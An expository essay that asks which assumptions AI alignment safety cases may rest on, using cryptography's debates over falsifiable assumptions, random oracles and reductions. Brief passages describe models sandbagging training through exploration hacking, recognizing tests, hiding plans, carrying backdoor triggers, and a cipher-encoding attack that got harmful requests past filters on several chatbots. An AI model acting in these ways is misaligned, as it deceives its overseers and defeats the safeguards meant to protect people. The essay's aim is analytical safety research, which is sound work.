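# Which assumptions an AI alignment argument may rest on: lessons from cryptography

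## Background: how a safety argument depends on its assumptions

An alignment argument is a chain of reasoning from stated assumptions to the conclusion that an AI system will not act against its developers' intentions in a harmful way. The assumptions may concern the model, the training that produced it, or the people who judged its answers during that training. If one of them is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument is no longer a reason to believe it. Cryptographers have faced the same problem for about four decades. Nearly every proof that an encryption or signature scheme is secure rests on assumptions, and cryptographers have argued at length over which ones are acceptable.

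### Safety cases

Alignment arguments usually appear inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases, and AI companies have begun to imitate them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

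*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) uses a standard notation with four main parts. A claim is a statement that the developer has to defend. An argument explains why certain subclaims or evidence are enough to establish a claim. The top claim splits into subclaims, which split again until every branch ends in evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. A defeater is a reason an argument might fail, written down so that the developer has to answer it.

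In Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind supports this with two further claims. The first is that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly the model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. The second is that the model falls short on at least one of the two, and the evidence for this is a set of tests.

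Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the tests. Their trouble was with the other branch, which leans on the premise that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples"; the reviewers found a short paragraph and judged it "an intuitive analogy". They also offered defeaters. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of stray orders. Nobody in either episode needed any stealth. (The Knight loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, so the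 CrowdStrike case carries most of the weight.)

Some safety cases combine separate lines of evidence, so one faulty line does not ruin the whole argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It supports this with four subclaims, each of which rates the danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify more confidence than each does alone, but this further assumes that they would not all fail for the same reason.

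### Proof by reduction

A cryptographic proof also goes from assumptions to a conclusion about safety, but under much stricter rules. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), the opening lecture of an MIT course, lists the steps: define the task, model the adversary, define what counts as a secure solution, build one, and prove it secure under a stated assumption. The proof is normally a reduction, which shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

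Digital signatures are a small example. A signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the published key to check a signature, but only someone with the secret key should be able to make one. In 1979 Leslie Lamport showed how to build signatures from any one-way function. Such a function *f* is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that an efficient program given *f*(*x*) for a random *x* has only a negligible probability of finding an input with that output.

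To sign a single bit, the signer picks two random values, *x*₀ and *x*₁, keeps them secret, and publishes *f*(*x*₀) and *f*(*x*₁). The signature on the bit 0 is *x*₀, and the signature on the bit 1 is *x*₁. A checker applies *f* to the signature and compares the result with the published value for that bit. For a message of *n* bits, the signer prepares *n* such pairs and reveals one value from each.

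Now suppose that someone has a forger. This is a program that reads the public key, asks for a signature on one message of its choice, and then, with probability ε, outputs a valid signature on a different message. MIT's *Digital Signatures* (2023), a set of course notes, shows how to turn the forger into a program that reverses *f* on a given value *y*:

1. Generate an ordinary pair of keys, then overwrite one randomly chosen entry of the public key with *y*. The forger cannot detect the swap, because *y* looks like every other entry.
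2. Let the forger ask for its signature. With probability one half the answer would require the secret value behind *y*, which is the very thing nobody has. In that case, give up.
3. Otherwise hand over the signature and collect the forgery. The forged message differs from the signed one in at least one bit. If it differs at the position where *y* sits, the forgery has to contain a value *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*, and the job is done.

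The last event has a chance of at least 1/*n*, so the new program reverses *f* with probability at least ε/2*n*. For messages of 256 bits, a forger that succeeds half the time yields a program that reverses *f* about once in 1,024 attempts, far too often for a one-way function. So if *f* is one-way, no such forger exists.

The result proves only that "if" statement. In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) calls the phrase "provable security" misleading because nobody proves a scheme secure; they reduce its security to the security of some simpler part. The reduction doesn't show that *f* is one-way, and nobody has proved that any function is. If P equaled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), there would be no one-way functions and no digital signatures. As MIT notes, any proof of this sort therefore needs an assumption.

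The definition of security also limits the result. Lamport's scheme is safe for one message per key. A signer who uses the same key to sign a message of all zeros and then a message of all ones reveals every secret value. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the adversary sees only one signature. It also doesn't cover a thief who copies the secret key off a disk.

The reduction lets cryptanalysts concentrate on *f* instead of attacking each new signature scheme separately. Years of failure to reverse *f* then count as evidence for the security of every scheme built on it. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this a win-win because either the scheme is secure or somebody has learned to solve a problem the field believed to be hard.

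### The random oracle

Lamport's signatures are large, and for many faster schemes nobody could find a reduction to an assumption as modest as the existence of one-way functions. In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proposed a way around this problem. Practical schemes often use a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short, scrambled-looking string. In one popular kind of signature, the signer hashes the message and then transforms the hash in a way that only the holder of the secret key can. The usual properties of hash functions, such as the difficulty of finding two texts with the same hash, are not enough to prove this kind of signature secure.

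Bellare and Rogaway therefore replace the hash function with a random oracle in the proof. A random oracle is an imaginary public function that gives a random answer to each new query and the same answer whenever that query is repeated. Everyone, including the attacker, can query it and gets the same answers. With this replacement, the proof works.

The designer first proves the scheme secure with the ideal function, then replaces that function with a real hash function such as SHA-256, called its instantiation. Bellare and Rogaway called this second step "heuristic in nature". The proof holds only inside the model, and trust in the substitution comes from experience. A real hash function cannot be a random oracle, because a short program computes it, while a full description of a random oracle would take infinitely many bits.

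Lamport's theorem is about the scheme that people run, and it holds if a certain statement about *f* is true, whereas a random oracle proof is about a scheme that nobody can build. Users cannot make the random oracle proof apply to the real scheme by assuming that SHA-256 is a random oracle, because that assumption is known to be false.

### How difficulty moves between premises

Take a toy alignment argument. A company trains an AI assistant to review code for security holes. During training, human graders award a point for each reported hole that they can confirm and deduct one for each false alarm. The company wants to conclude that the assistant, in use, reports every hole it detects, and it offers three premises:

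1. In training, the behaviour that scores highest is to report every hole the assistant detects.
2. Training produces an assistant with the highest-scoring behaviour.
3. The assistant behaves in use as it did at the end of training.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is hard to defend. The first fails if some holes are too subtle for the graders, who then mark correct reports as false alarms. The second fails if training produces a mediocre assistant. The third fails if the assistant behaves differently when nobody is grading.

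Suppose the company now weakens the first two premises to make them easier to defend. The first becomes "the highest-scoring behaviour is to report every hole that the graders can confirm", which the scoring rule makes true almost by definition. The second becomes "the assistant's score has stopped rising", which a plot can show. Both are now almost indisputable, but the old third premise no longer completes the argument. The company has to replace it with something like "an assistant whose score has stopped rising, under graders who miss some holes, will in use report every hole it detects, including those no grader could have confirmed". This one premise now has to cover the graders' blind spots, the shortcomings of training and the change from training to use.

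This follows from logic, whatever the example. If K is the conclusion and A and B are the first two premises, the weakest third premise that completes the argument is "if A and B, then K". The closer A and B are to certain, the closer this premise is to K itself, and an argument that assumes K gives no reason to believe K. Counting the well-supported premises doesn't help either. If the company is 99 percent sure of each of the first two premises and 60 percent sure of the third, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 42 percent, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 58 percent likely.

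The company could hide the difficulty more neatly by keeping the original premises and adding, for the sake of analysis, an ideal grader who confirms every real hole and rejects every false one. The first premise then follows from the scoring rule, and no premise on the list looks stretched. The difficulty no longer appears in the list, but it returns when real people replace the ideal grader. This replacement corresponds to the second step of the random oracle method.

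Safety arguments for formally verified AI also depend on assumptions. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that developers combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verification can be as rigorous as any mathematics, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that the guarantee is still conditional on the specification and the world model being correct.

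Moving the difficulty into an assumption is not wrong in itself. Lamport's reduction moves the whole question of whether anyone can forge a signature into the premise that *f* is one-way. This is useful because people can state that premise without mentioning signatures, and can attack it directly. The toy argument moved the difficulty into a claim about one company's assistant and graders, which nobody outside that company has any reason or means to study.

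### Debate, and three things called assumptions

Much of the theory behind alignment arguments concerns debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human or a model of a human judges the argument, and the verdict determines the systems' rewards. The method is meant for questions the judge could not settle alone, and the theory is that a flaw is easier to recognize once an opponent has pointed it out. To save effort, the debaters usually argue about one disputed sub-claim, then one disputed part of that, and the judge rules only on the last small point. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players follows one path through the tree of possible moves but is still evidence about who plays better. The hope is that both debaters give honest answers at equilibrium,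 when neither can gain by changing strategy. One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find even when both know it exists. Newer designs such as prover-estimator debate are meant to make using such an argument a losing move. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) raises a different worry, that the method assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which "may not be realistic".

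In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Pfau describes a safety case built on debate. Theory has to show that every equilibrium of the debate game is honest, and evidence has to show that training reached an equilibrium. The published sketch by Buhl and colleagues adds that the system must stay honest once it is in use and that the setting must tolerate some errors. It also states what it calls its key assumptions. These, with the rest of the sketch, show that people use the word "assumption" loosely, for at least three different things.

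An assumption can be a claim about the world, such as the sketch's assumption that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that matter. This claim is either true or false, and experiments can provide evidence about it. The assumption that *f* is one-way is also a claim about the world.

An assumption can also be a simplification inside a model, like the random oracle, which everyone knows to be unreal. The sketch measures debate against an imaginary computation that would lay out every possible argument and counterargument and show each path to a judge, which would take too much computation for anyone to run. The test of such an assumption is how much of the conclusion still holds when something real replaces the simplification.

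An assumption can also be an unsolved task written down as a premise. The sketch's list of key assumptions includes "We need a solution to exploration hacking". Exploration hacking means that a model in training avoids certain well-rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how to rule it out. Project planners use the word "assumption" in this sense. Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, a British civil service guide, defines an assumption as "an unknown that is taken as being a fact", and adds that planners can treat assumptions as risks. Listing unsolved tasks this way is sensible in a project plan, because it tells the manager what has to be finished before launch, but it leaves a gap in a safety argument, because evidence cannot count for or against a solution that nobody has proposed.

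The same phrase can be read as a factual claim, a simplification or a task. "The judge is always right" is false as a claim about people, may be harmless as a simplification in a theorem, and as a task means "build a judge who is right often enough". If an argument doesn't specify which reading is intended, it can seem plausible under one reading while its conclusion depends on a stronger one.

### Four answers

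Which assumptions, then, may an alignment argument rest on? Cryptography and AI safety between them offer four answers.

One answer is that an assumption is acceptable only if somebody could demonstrate that it is false, and only if it makes sense without mention of the scheme it supports. A second is that it must hold even in the worst case anyone can construct. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) strengthened the case for this requirement by constructing schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real function replaces it. A third, more forgiving answer, from Bellare and Rogaway, is that an idealization its users declare openly gives real evidence of security, though less than a proof. The fourth is that cryptography is the wrong model, because making an AI system safe is an engineering job, in which reliability comes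 from improving and combining many imperfect parts and doesn't depend on any single premise. Even Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, who want to apply the cryptographic recipe to machine learning, list formalizing "doing what humans want" among the difficulties, and the recipe has to start with a definition.

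## The view that assumptions must be testable and independent of the scheme

The demand that assumptions be testable and independent comes from theoretical cryptographers, who worry about circular proofs. Moni Naor gives an example in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003). Alice tells Bob that she has designed a signature scheme with very short keys and signatures, and Bob asks what it rests on. Alice names a new permutation, a new hash function, and the assumption that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on another one. Her reasoning is valid, but her assumption is hardly different from "this signature scheme is secure", so it gives Bob no more reason to trust the scheme.

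### Ranking assumptions by the cost of refuting them

Naor wanted a way to compare assumptions that did not depend on taste, and he began by asking for numbers. An assumption should give the size *n* of the problem, a bound *t* on the attacker's running time and a bound ε on the attacker's chance of success. For factoring, somebody picks two random primes *p* and *q* of *n* bits each and publishes their product *N*. The assumption is that every program *A* with running time at most *t* satisfies

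Pr[*A*(*N*) = (*p*, *q*)] ≤ ε,

where the probability runs over the choice of *N* and any coins that *A* flips.

He then ranked assumptions by what it would take to show that they are false. He pictured a public challenge in which a designer publishes a puzzle that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and others can check the solution without trusting the solver.

Designing such a puzzle is tricky, even for factoring. Let ε be one in a million, and suppose that some program can factor only two in every million products. The assumption is then false. But if the designer publishes one random product as the puzzle, the program will almost certainly fail to factor it, and the assumption will seem to hold. A list of several million products would show that the assumption is false, but the puzzle would be very long. Naor instead publishes a short hash function and a target value, which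 together pick out millions of numbers without listing them. A solver wins by presenting two primes whose product hashes to the target. The checker tests the two numbers for primality, multiplies them and computes one hash.

This gave him three classes of assumption, and a remainder that fits none of them:

| Class | What it takes to check a refutation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | A short puzzle and a quick check, at a cost that grows with log(1/ε) | Factoring is hard; a given permutation is one-way |
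| Falsifiable | A puzzle and a check at a cost that may grow with 1/ε | Taking roots modulo a product of two secret primes is hard (the RSA assumption); a given function is one-way |
| Somewhat falsifiable | The checker may have to run the attacker's program | A given signature scheme is unforgeable; the standard cipher AES is secure |
| None of these | No known way to tell whether the attacker has succeeded | Anyone who outputs certain pairs of numbers "knows" the exponent behind them |

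The difference between the top two rows matters when ε is tiny. If ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, then log(1/ε) is 80, while 1/ε is about 10²⁴, and nobody can write down a puzzle of that length.

In Naor's terms, a security proof is interesting when it bases a requirement on an assumption that is easier to falsify. Lamport's proof does so, because the requirement that nobody can forge the signatures is somewhat falsifiable, while the assumption that *f* is one-way is falsifiable, or efficiently falsifiable if *f* is a permutation. In Alice's proof, the requirement and the assumption fall in the same category.

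The example in the bottom row is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption. An attacker receives two numbers, *g* and *h* = *g*ˣ modulo a prime, with *x* kept secret, and has to output a pair *g*ᶻ, *h*ᶻ. The only method anyone can think of is to choose *z* first and raise both numbers to that power. So the assumption is that for every program that outputs such pairs, there is a second program that outputs the same pairs together with *z*. To refute this, a critic has to present a program of the first kind and show that no such second program exists, and nobody knows a quick way to check that.

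Arguments about debate tend to need premises with the same structure, in which every misleading argument has a feasible opponent who can expose it. Producing a misleading argument that one opponent failed to expose does not refute such a premise, because a better opponent might have exposed it.

Naor's ranking does not account for how long and how hard people have tried to break an assumption, which he calls a major reason to adopt one. AES is in the same row as Alice's untested scheme, and he did not offer the ranking as a measure of trust. The most outstanding open problem his method raises, he says, is to find a fast cipher that rests on an efficiently falsifiable assumption. Because security experts often call the human user the weakest link, he also asked for falsifiable assumptions about what users can do, and for security proofs that start from them. An alignment argument that relies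 on human judges needs falsifiable assumptions about what those judges can do.

### A referee who can tell who won

Cryptographers now mostly use a simpler definition, which Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, adapted from Naor's. An assumption is falsifiable if it can take the form of a game between an adversary and an efficient challenger, and the challenger can efficiently decide whether the adversary won. With explicit bounds, the assumption is that every adversary *A* with running time at most *t* satisfies

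Pr[*A* wins against *C*] ≤ *c* + ε.

Here *C* is the challenger and *c* is the chance of winning by guessing, which is 0 when *A* must find an answer and ½ when *A* must tell two things apart. The challenger may exchange many messages with the adversary, so this definition covers roughly the top three rows of the table. It does not cover the knowledge-of-exponent assumption.

Gentry and Wichs wrote down the definition of a falsifiable assumption to prove a limit on what such assumptions can support. Their result concerns succinct non-interactive arguments, which are single short messages that convince a reader that a much longer statement is true. Micali showed in 1994 how to make such messages with a random oracle. Gentry and Wichs proved that no black-box reduction can establish the security of any such construction from any falsifiable assumption. A black-box reduction uses the attacker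 only through its inputs and outputs, as almost all reductions in cryptography do. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) proves related barriers for constructions that have to meet only a weaker standard of soundness. So a cryptographer who insists on falsifiable assumptions cannot prove the security of this useful tool in the usual way.

### Why a testable assumption can still be circular

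In their position paper *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) argued that falsifiability alone is too weak a requirement. Alice's assumption is falsifiable because it can be stated as a game in which the challenger generates keys, signs whatever messages the adversary requests, and checks the forgery at the end. The same is true of the assumption that any scheme is secure, as long as a program can recognize when the scheme fails. At the extreme, every designer could assume that their scheme is secure and then call it provably secure under that assumption.

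They thought the field was drifting that way. There had been a sharp increase in new assumptions that were complex to define, difficult to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the constructions they supported. Many came from work on obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works while still letting it run.

The governing principle of "Cryptographic Assumptions: A Position Paper" is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction. The paper recommends "complexity assumptions", which are either search or decision assumptions. A search assumption, such as the hardness of factoring, has an efficient procedure *D* that generates problems and an efficient test *R* that checks answers. It asserts that no efficient program, given a problem *x* from *D*, finds an answer *y* that passes *R*, except with negligible probability. A decision assumption has two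 efficient procedures, *D*₀ and *D*₁, and asserts that no efficient program can tell which of them produced a given sample noticeably better than by tossing a coin. An example is the assumption that a generator's output looks random.

In both forms the attacker receives one problem and returns one answer. Alice's assumption fits neither form, because her attacker can request signatures along the way. But an assumption can fit one of these forms and still depend on the scheme. "Nobody can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 under my new scheme" is a decision assumption, and it is as circular as Alice's. Someone still has to ask whether the statement would interest a person who had never heard of the scheme.

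Goldwasser and Kalai also separate generic assumptions, such as "one-way functions exist", from concrete ones, such as "factoring is hard". Cryptographers generally prefer to build on a generic assumption, because the construction then survives if any single candidate fails. But they regard a generic assumption as useless until someone proposes a concrete candidate that others can attack.

Some of the newer assumptions were families containing a separate assumption for every input, or about 10³⁰ assumptions for 100-bit inputs. Refuting one does not refute the others, and a designer who needs only the assumption that matches a particular use is close to assuming that this use is secure.

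Other assumptions restrict how the attacker may compute. In the generic group model, the attacker may combine the elements of a mathematical group but may not look at how a computer writes them down, although real attackers do. In the random oracle model, the attacker likewise may not examine the hash function's code. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption allows only one way to compute the answer.

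They also prefer assumptions based on problems that stay hard for an attacker who has learned something about the secret, because real devices leak parts of their secrets through power consumption and timing. Cryptographers have proved that versions of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from noisy linear equations, are robust to partial leakage.

All these criteria rest on the win-win idea that a refutation should itself be valuable. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan quote Silvio Micali: "Either way, science wins." A fast factoring algorithm would be a major discovery in number theory, whereas a forger for Alice's scheme would show only that her scheme is broken. Goldwasser and Kalai call an assumption safe if it is of interest whether it turns out true or false, which does not mean that it is likely to be true. A reader deciding whether to rely on a scheme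 needs to know both whether its assumption is safe in this sense and whether it is likely to be true.

### Attempts to apply the method to AI

Security researchers who work on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, have noticed that they have no equivalent of the assumption that factoring is hard. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts agents with operating systems, which rely on a trusted core that attackers cannot tamper with, and with cryptography, which relies on hard problems. For agents, "it is unclear what the security assumption could be".

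In the 2025 talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan presented an assumption that does follow the strict rules. Many systems turn images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Apple's NeuralHash (2021) used this to compare photographs on a phone with a database. An attacker might look for two unrelated images with nearly identical lists, perhaps to frame the owner of one of them.

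The defence adds a step after the trained network, which multiplies its output by a random matrix *A* with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is smaller than *n*. On its own this is easy to attack, because anyone who knows *A* can compute a vector that *A* sends to zero. The designers therefore admit only vectors whose entries are whole numbers between −*b* and *b*. The attacker now has to find a non-zero vector *x* of that kind which *A* shrinks to a fraction κ of its length or less:

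‖*Ax*‖ / √*m* ≤ κ‖*x*‖.

No such vector exists if κ is very small, and a known algorithm finds one if κ is large enough. The conjecture is that for values in between, solutions exist but no efficient program can find them. The researchers have ruled out one class of algorithms in that range, and Vaikuntanathan asked the audience to try to break the assumption. If the assumption holds, the extra step distorts distances by a factor of at most about *bn*/*m*, even for vectors that an efficient attacker has chosen.

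The conjecture has stated parameters, does not refer to images, and can be tested by anyone, since checking a claimed solution takes one multiplication. It would therefore satisfy Goldwasser and Kalai. But the conjecture is about random matrices. The trained network in front of the matrix still has to give unrelated images different lists, and the theorem provides no evidence that the network does this.

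In the talk, Vaikuntanathan also reported findings by Ankur Moitra, Allen Liu and others about trained language models. They studied a table with a row for every possible opening of a text, a column for every possible continuation, and in each cell the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to that continuation. They found that for production models this table is close to a low-rank one, apart from scattered exceptions. In a low-rank table, a few rows determine all the others. In Vaikuntanathan's example, the row for a story about a boy named Jack who loved frogs is approximately a weighted sum of the rows for three strings of near-nonsense, one of which is "wearing gathered eyes hide bone".

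This could help against backdoors, which are secret triggers that a dishonest trainer plants to change a model's answers. A user could avoid the trigger by asking the model unrelated questions instead of the risky one and reconstructing the answer from its replies. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues have proved that such repairs work for classifiers whose labels follow certain simple patterns, such as nearly linear functions, but they have no such theorem for language models. Vaikuntanathan said of alignment itself that "we still do not have definition(s)", and in a July 2026 seminar he listed frameworks for definitions among cryptography's lasting contributions.

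Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan devoted two lectures of their spring 2026 course to alignment. Several of the most relevant theorems in their opening lecture assume that some cryptographic problem is hard and conclude that a safety method must fail, whereas a safety argument would conclude that the method works. One of these theorems concerns filters that screen requests before a model sees them. A time-lock puzzle is an encoding that takes a known amount of time to open, however many computers work on it. If such puzzles exist, a user can hide a harmful request in one that the model has time to open but a filter that runs for less time does not. Greg Gluch, in the talk *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, describes the general result as a proof that filters without access to the model's internals cannot achieve alignment by themselves. In 2025 Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues carried out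 a cruder version of the attack, hiding requests in a simple substitution cipher and getting them past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 3 and Mistral's Le Chat.

An impossibility proof can borrow its assumption from cryptography, but a proof that a model is safe usually needs an assumption about the model itself. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe one exception, the self-proving model, which must prove to a separate verification program that each answer is correct. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, however the model was trained, so the user doesn't have to assume anything about the training. But somebody must first write a verifier that can recognize a correct proof of the answer. People can do this for some mathematical problems, but nobody has done it for the property "acts as its developers intend".

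*A perspective on AI safety*, a short research note from 2025, suggests that assumptions about models could come from regularities researchers have found across many models. Scaling laws, for example, predict how a model's error falls as its developers add data and computing power, and work on representation engineering finds that directions in a network's internal activity correspond to concepts. The note proposes stating such regularities as explicit assumptions, either on average or in the worst case, deriving defences from them, and having attackers try to break the assumptions themselves. If a defence failed, its designers could then tell whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in the assumptions about the model. This is still only a proposal, as the note contains no theorem, defence or experiment.

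Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to apply cryptography's formalism to AI in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists what a formal theory of agent security would need: a language for stating security properties, a model of the attacker's powers, and theorems for combining secure parts into a secure whole. Villa and colleagues offer a first version of each.

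In this framework, an AI system consists of a learning procedure and an answering procedure. A predicate φ takes a prompt, its context and the result, and returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. A system is *p*-complete if, with no attacker present, φ is true with probability at least *p*. In the security game, an attacker may have any of four powers: to see the model, to tamper with its training data, to tamper with the context of a prompt, or to query the model freely. The attacker wins if φ is false, and the system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker wins with probability above (1 − *p*) + ε. If *p* is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, a secure system may fail up to 11 percent of the time under attack, since it may fail 10 percent of the time without one.

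Villa and colleagues use this framework to prove two results. The first is that privacy can conflict with usefulness. Under a common definition of privacy for training data, a model that hides which example it learned from cannot learn to tell cats from dogs. The second is a composition theorem, which says that if one module proposes answers that meet one half of φ, and a second module correctly judges whether they meet the other half, the combination is secure for the whole of φ. The theorem assumes that both modules are secure, and they ran no experiments.

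The difficulty is φ, which they say is "not implementable". For an assumption to be falsifiable, Gentry and Wichs require a challenger that can efficiently decide who won. If nobody can compute φ, no such challenger exists, and "this agent is secure" is not a falsifiable assumption. The framework usefully clarifies what a proof would have to establish, but it doesn't yet supply a premise that an outsider could refute.

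### Eight questions for an assumption about a learned model

No standards body or research group has published a version of these criteria for learned models. The questions below are only a translation of the cryptographic criteria, and neither Naor nor Goldwasser and Kalai have endorsed them. The main example is the toy company's claim about its code-review assistant: an assistant whose score has stopped rising under graders who miss some holes will, when in use, report every hole it detects.

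1. Can someone state the assumption without mentioning the safety scheme? The company's claim fails here. A more independent version would be that models trained on imperfectly graded bug reports still report at least 99 percent of the holes that they can identify when asked directly. Another laboratory would have a reason to study that.

2. Can a critic demonstrate a break cheaply, to a referee who can recognize one? A referee who plants the holes knows the right answer beforehand. For holes that nobody has discovered there is no such referee.

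3. Does the assumption specify the attacker's computing power, the error rate and the distribution of inputs? "Rarely misses a hole" cannot be refuted. "Misses at most one in 10,000 planted holes in code from public repositories, when the attacker has a day on 1,000 chips to choose where to plant them" can be.

4. Is it one claim, or one for every input? If the company makes a fresh assumption about each file, a failure on one file leaves all the other assumptions intact. If it makes a single claim about all files, or about a distribution of them, failures anywhere count against it.

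5. Does it dictate how the model computes? A developer who assumes that a model cannot plan to conceal something without writing the plan in its visible reasoning has restricted the adversary in the way the generic group model does. The model may have another route.

6. Does it survive more optimization, or more information? Further training may teach the assistant which holes its graders overlook. It may also learn to recognize tests, which would correspond to a leak of the secret.

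7. Is it weaker than the conclusion? A simple check is to delete the other premises, or at least those that nobody disputes. If the conclusion still follows, the assumption was carrying the whole argument. The company's claim does not pass this check.

8. Does it have a concrete instance? "Some training method produces honest reporters" is generic. It becomes useful when somebody names a method, a model and a dataset that others can attack.

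The low-rank regularity does better than the company's claim on most of these questions. Researchers can state it without mentioning backdoors and test it by sampling rows and columns of the table. It restricts only the model's outputs, not how the model computes them. Further training might destroy it, so the sixth question is open.

Its weak point is the distribution of inputs. A backdoored model could follow the regularity except on the rare inputs that contain the trigger, and a random sample would almost certainly miss those. Naor found the same problem in factoring, where a random puzzle is unlikely to be one of the two products in a million that are easy. Naor's solver could find the easy products by running the factoring program on every number in the set, but an auditor who doesn't know a model's trigger has no such program.

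The second question is a problem for assumptions about human judges. An experimenter can test whether judges reward correct answers by giving them questions whose answers the experimenter knows but keeps from them. Naor allows something similar for pseudorandom generators, where the checker keeps a private record of which strings were truly random. The assumption about judges is therefore falsifiable for questions with known answers. But often nobody knows the answers to the questions that debate is meant for. An argument that extends the tested claim to those questions must also assume that judges do about as well on them, and no efficient referee can directly decide a game about that assumption.

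### New assumptions as invitations to refute

One objection to the strict view is that it would have ruled out public-key cryptography at the start. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the RSA system soon afterwards. Both groups relied on assumptions that hardly anyone had studied. The RSA assumption even looks a little circular, since it is essentially that the system's central function is hard to reverse.

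Goldwasser and Kalai themselves accept that the field must sometimes embrace work that rests on new assumptions, and that modern cryptography began that way. But they ask that each new assumption be an invitation to refute or simplify it, which requires its proposers to say clearly what they are assuming.

RSA met that condition because its assumption is a short statement about taking roots modulo *N*, which a mathematician can study without any interest in secret messages. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit *N*. A team of volunteers factored the number in 1994. This showed that 129 digits were too few, but it did not refute the assumption for larger numbers. People can draw that distinction only because the assumption includes a size *n*.

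Goldwasser took the same attitude to the latest attacks on cryptography. Eli Ben-Sasson, in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), reports that Anthropic has identified an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser's response, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), includes the line "Stress-testing cryptography strengthens it." According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she thinks the findings do not show that current encryption is failing, but do add to the need for flexible defences.

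This reply justifies publishing and studying a new assumption, but it gives much less support to a company that wants to rely on one at once. Oded Goldreich separates these activities in *On Cryptographic Assumptions* (2013). He argues that theorists should never write "we have a scheme" when they mean "we have a scheme, assuming A", and should pay close attention to the differences between assumptions. Someone who needs a working system within five years has to accept some assumptions and choose among them by cost and risk. That person also assumes more than the theorist does, because a practical assumption includes a key size and the computing power that attackers can buy at a given date.

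Like RSA's users, AI developers have to rely on assumptions in practice, but they have less time to test them first. Web commerce began to depend on RSA in the mid-1990s, when researchers had been free to attack its assumption for nearly twenty years. Developers now release new models within months of one another, so an assumption about a particular model will seldom have been public for long before somebody has to rely on it.

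## The view that assumptions must survive the worst case anyone can construct

Developers who cannot wait twenty years for attackers to test an assumption can at least try to break it on paper. Some cryptographers and alignment researchers make this the main test. They hold that an assumption cannot support a safety argument if anyone can describe a consistent case in which it is false, even a strange case that has never occurred.

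Taken literally, this rule would exclude even the assumption that factoring is hard, because nobody has ruled out a fast factoring algorithm. People who use the rule instead apply it to general claims that a single counterexample can refute, such as "this scheme is secure with any good hash function" or "this training method is safe whatever the network learns".

### A party that gives away its secret

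The cryptographic model for this method is Canetti and colleagues' work on the random oracle. They asked whether any single class of real functions could replace the oracle in every scheme that is secure with it, and keep all of those schemes secure.

No single fixed function can safely replace a random oracle in every protocol. Suppose a designer proposes a function *f* with 256-bit outputs. A critic can then write a protocol in which one party holds a secret and, on receiving a message *m*, queries the oracle on *m* and reveals the secret if the answer equals *f*(*m*). With a random oracle, the two values match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the secret is safe. When *f* replaces the oracle, they always match, so the party reveals the secret to anyone who sends a message.

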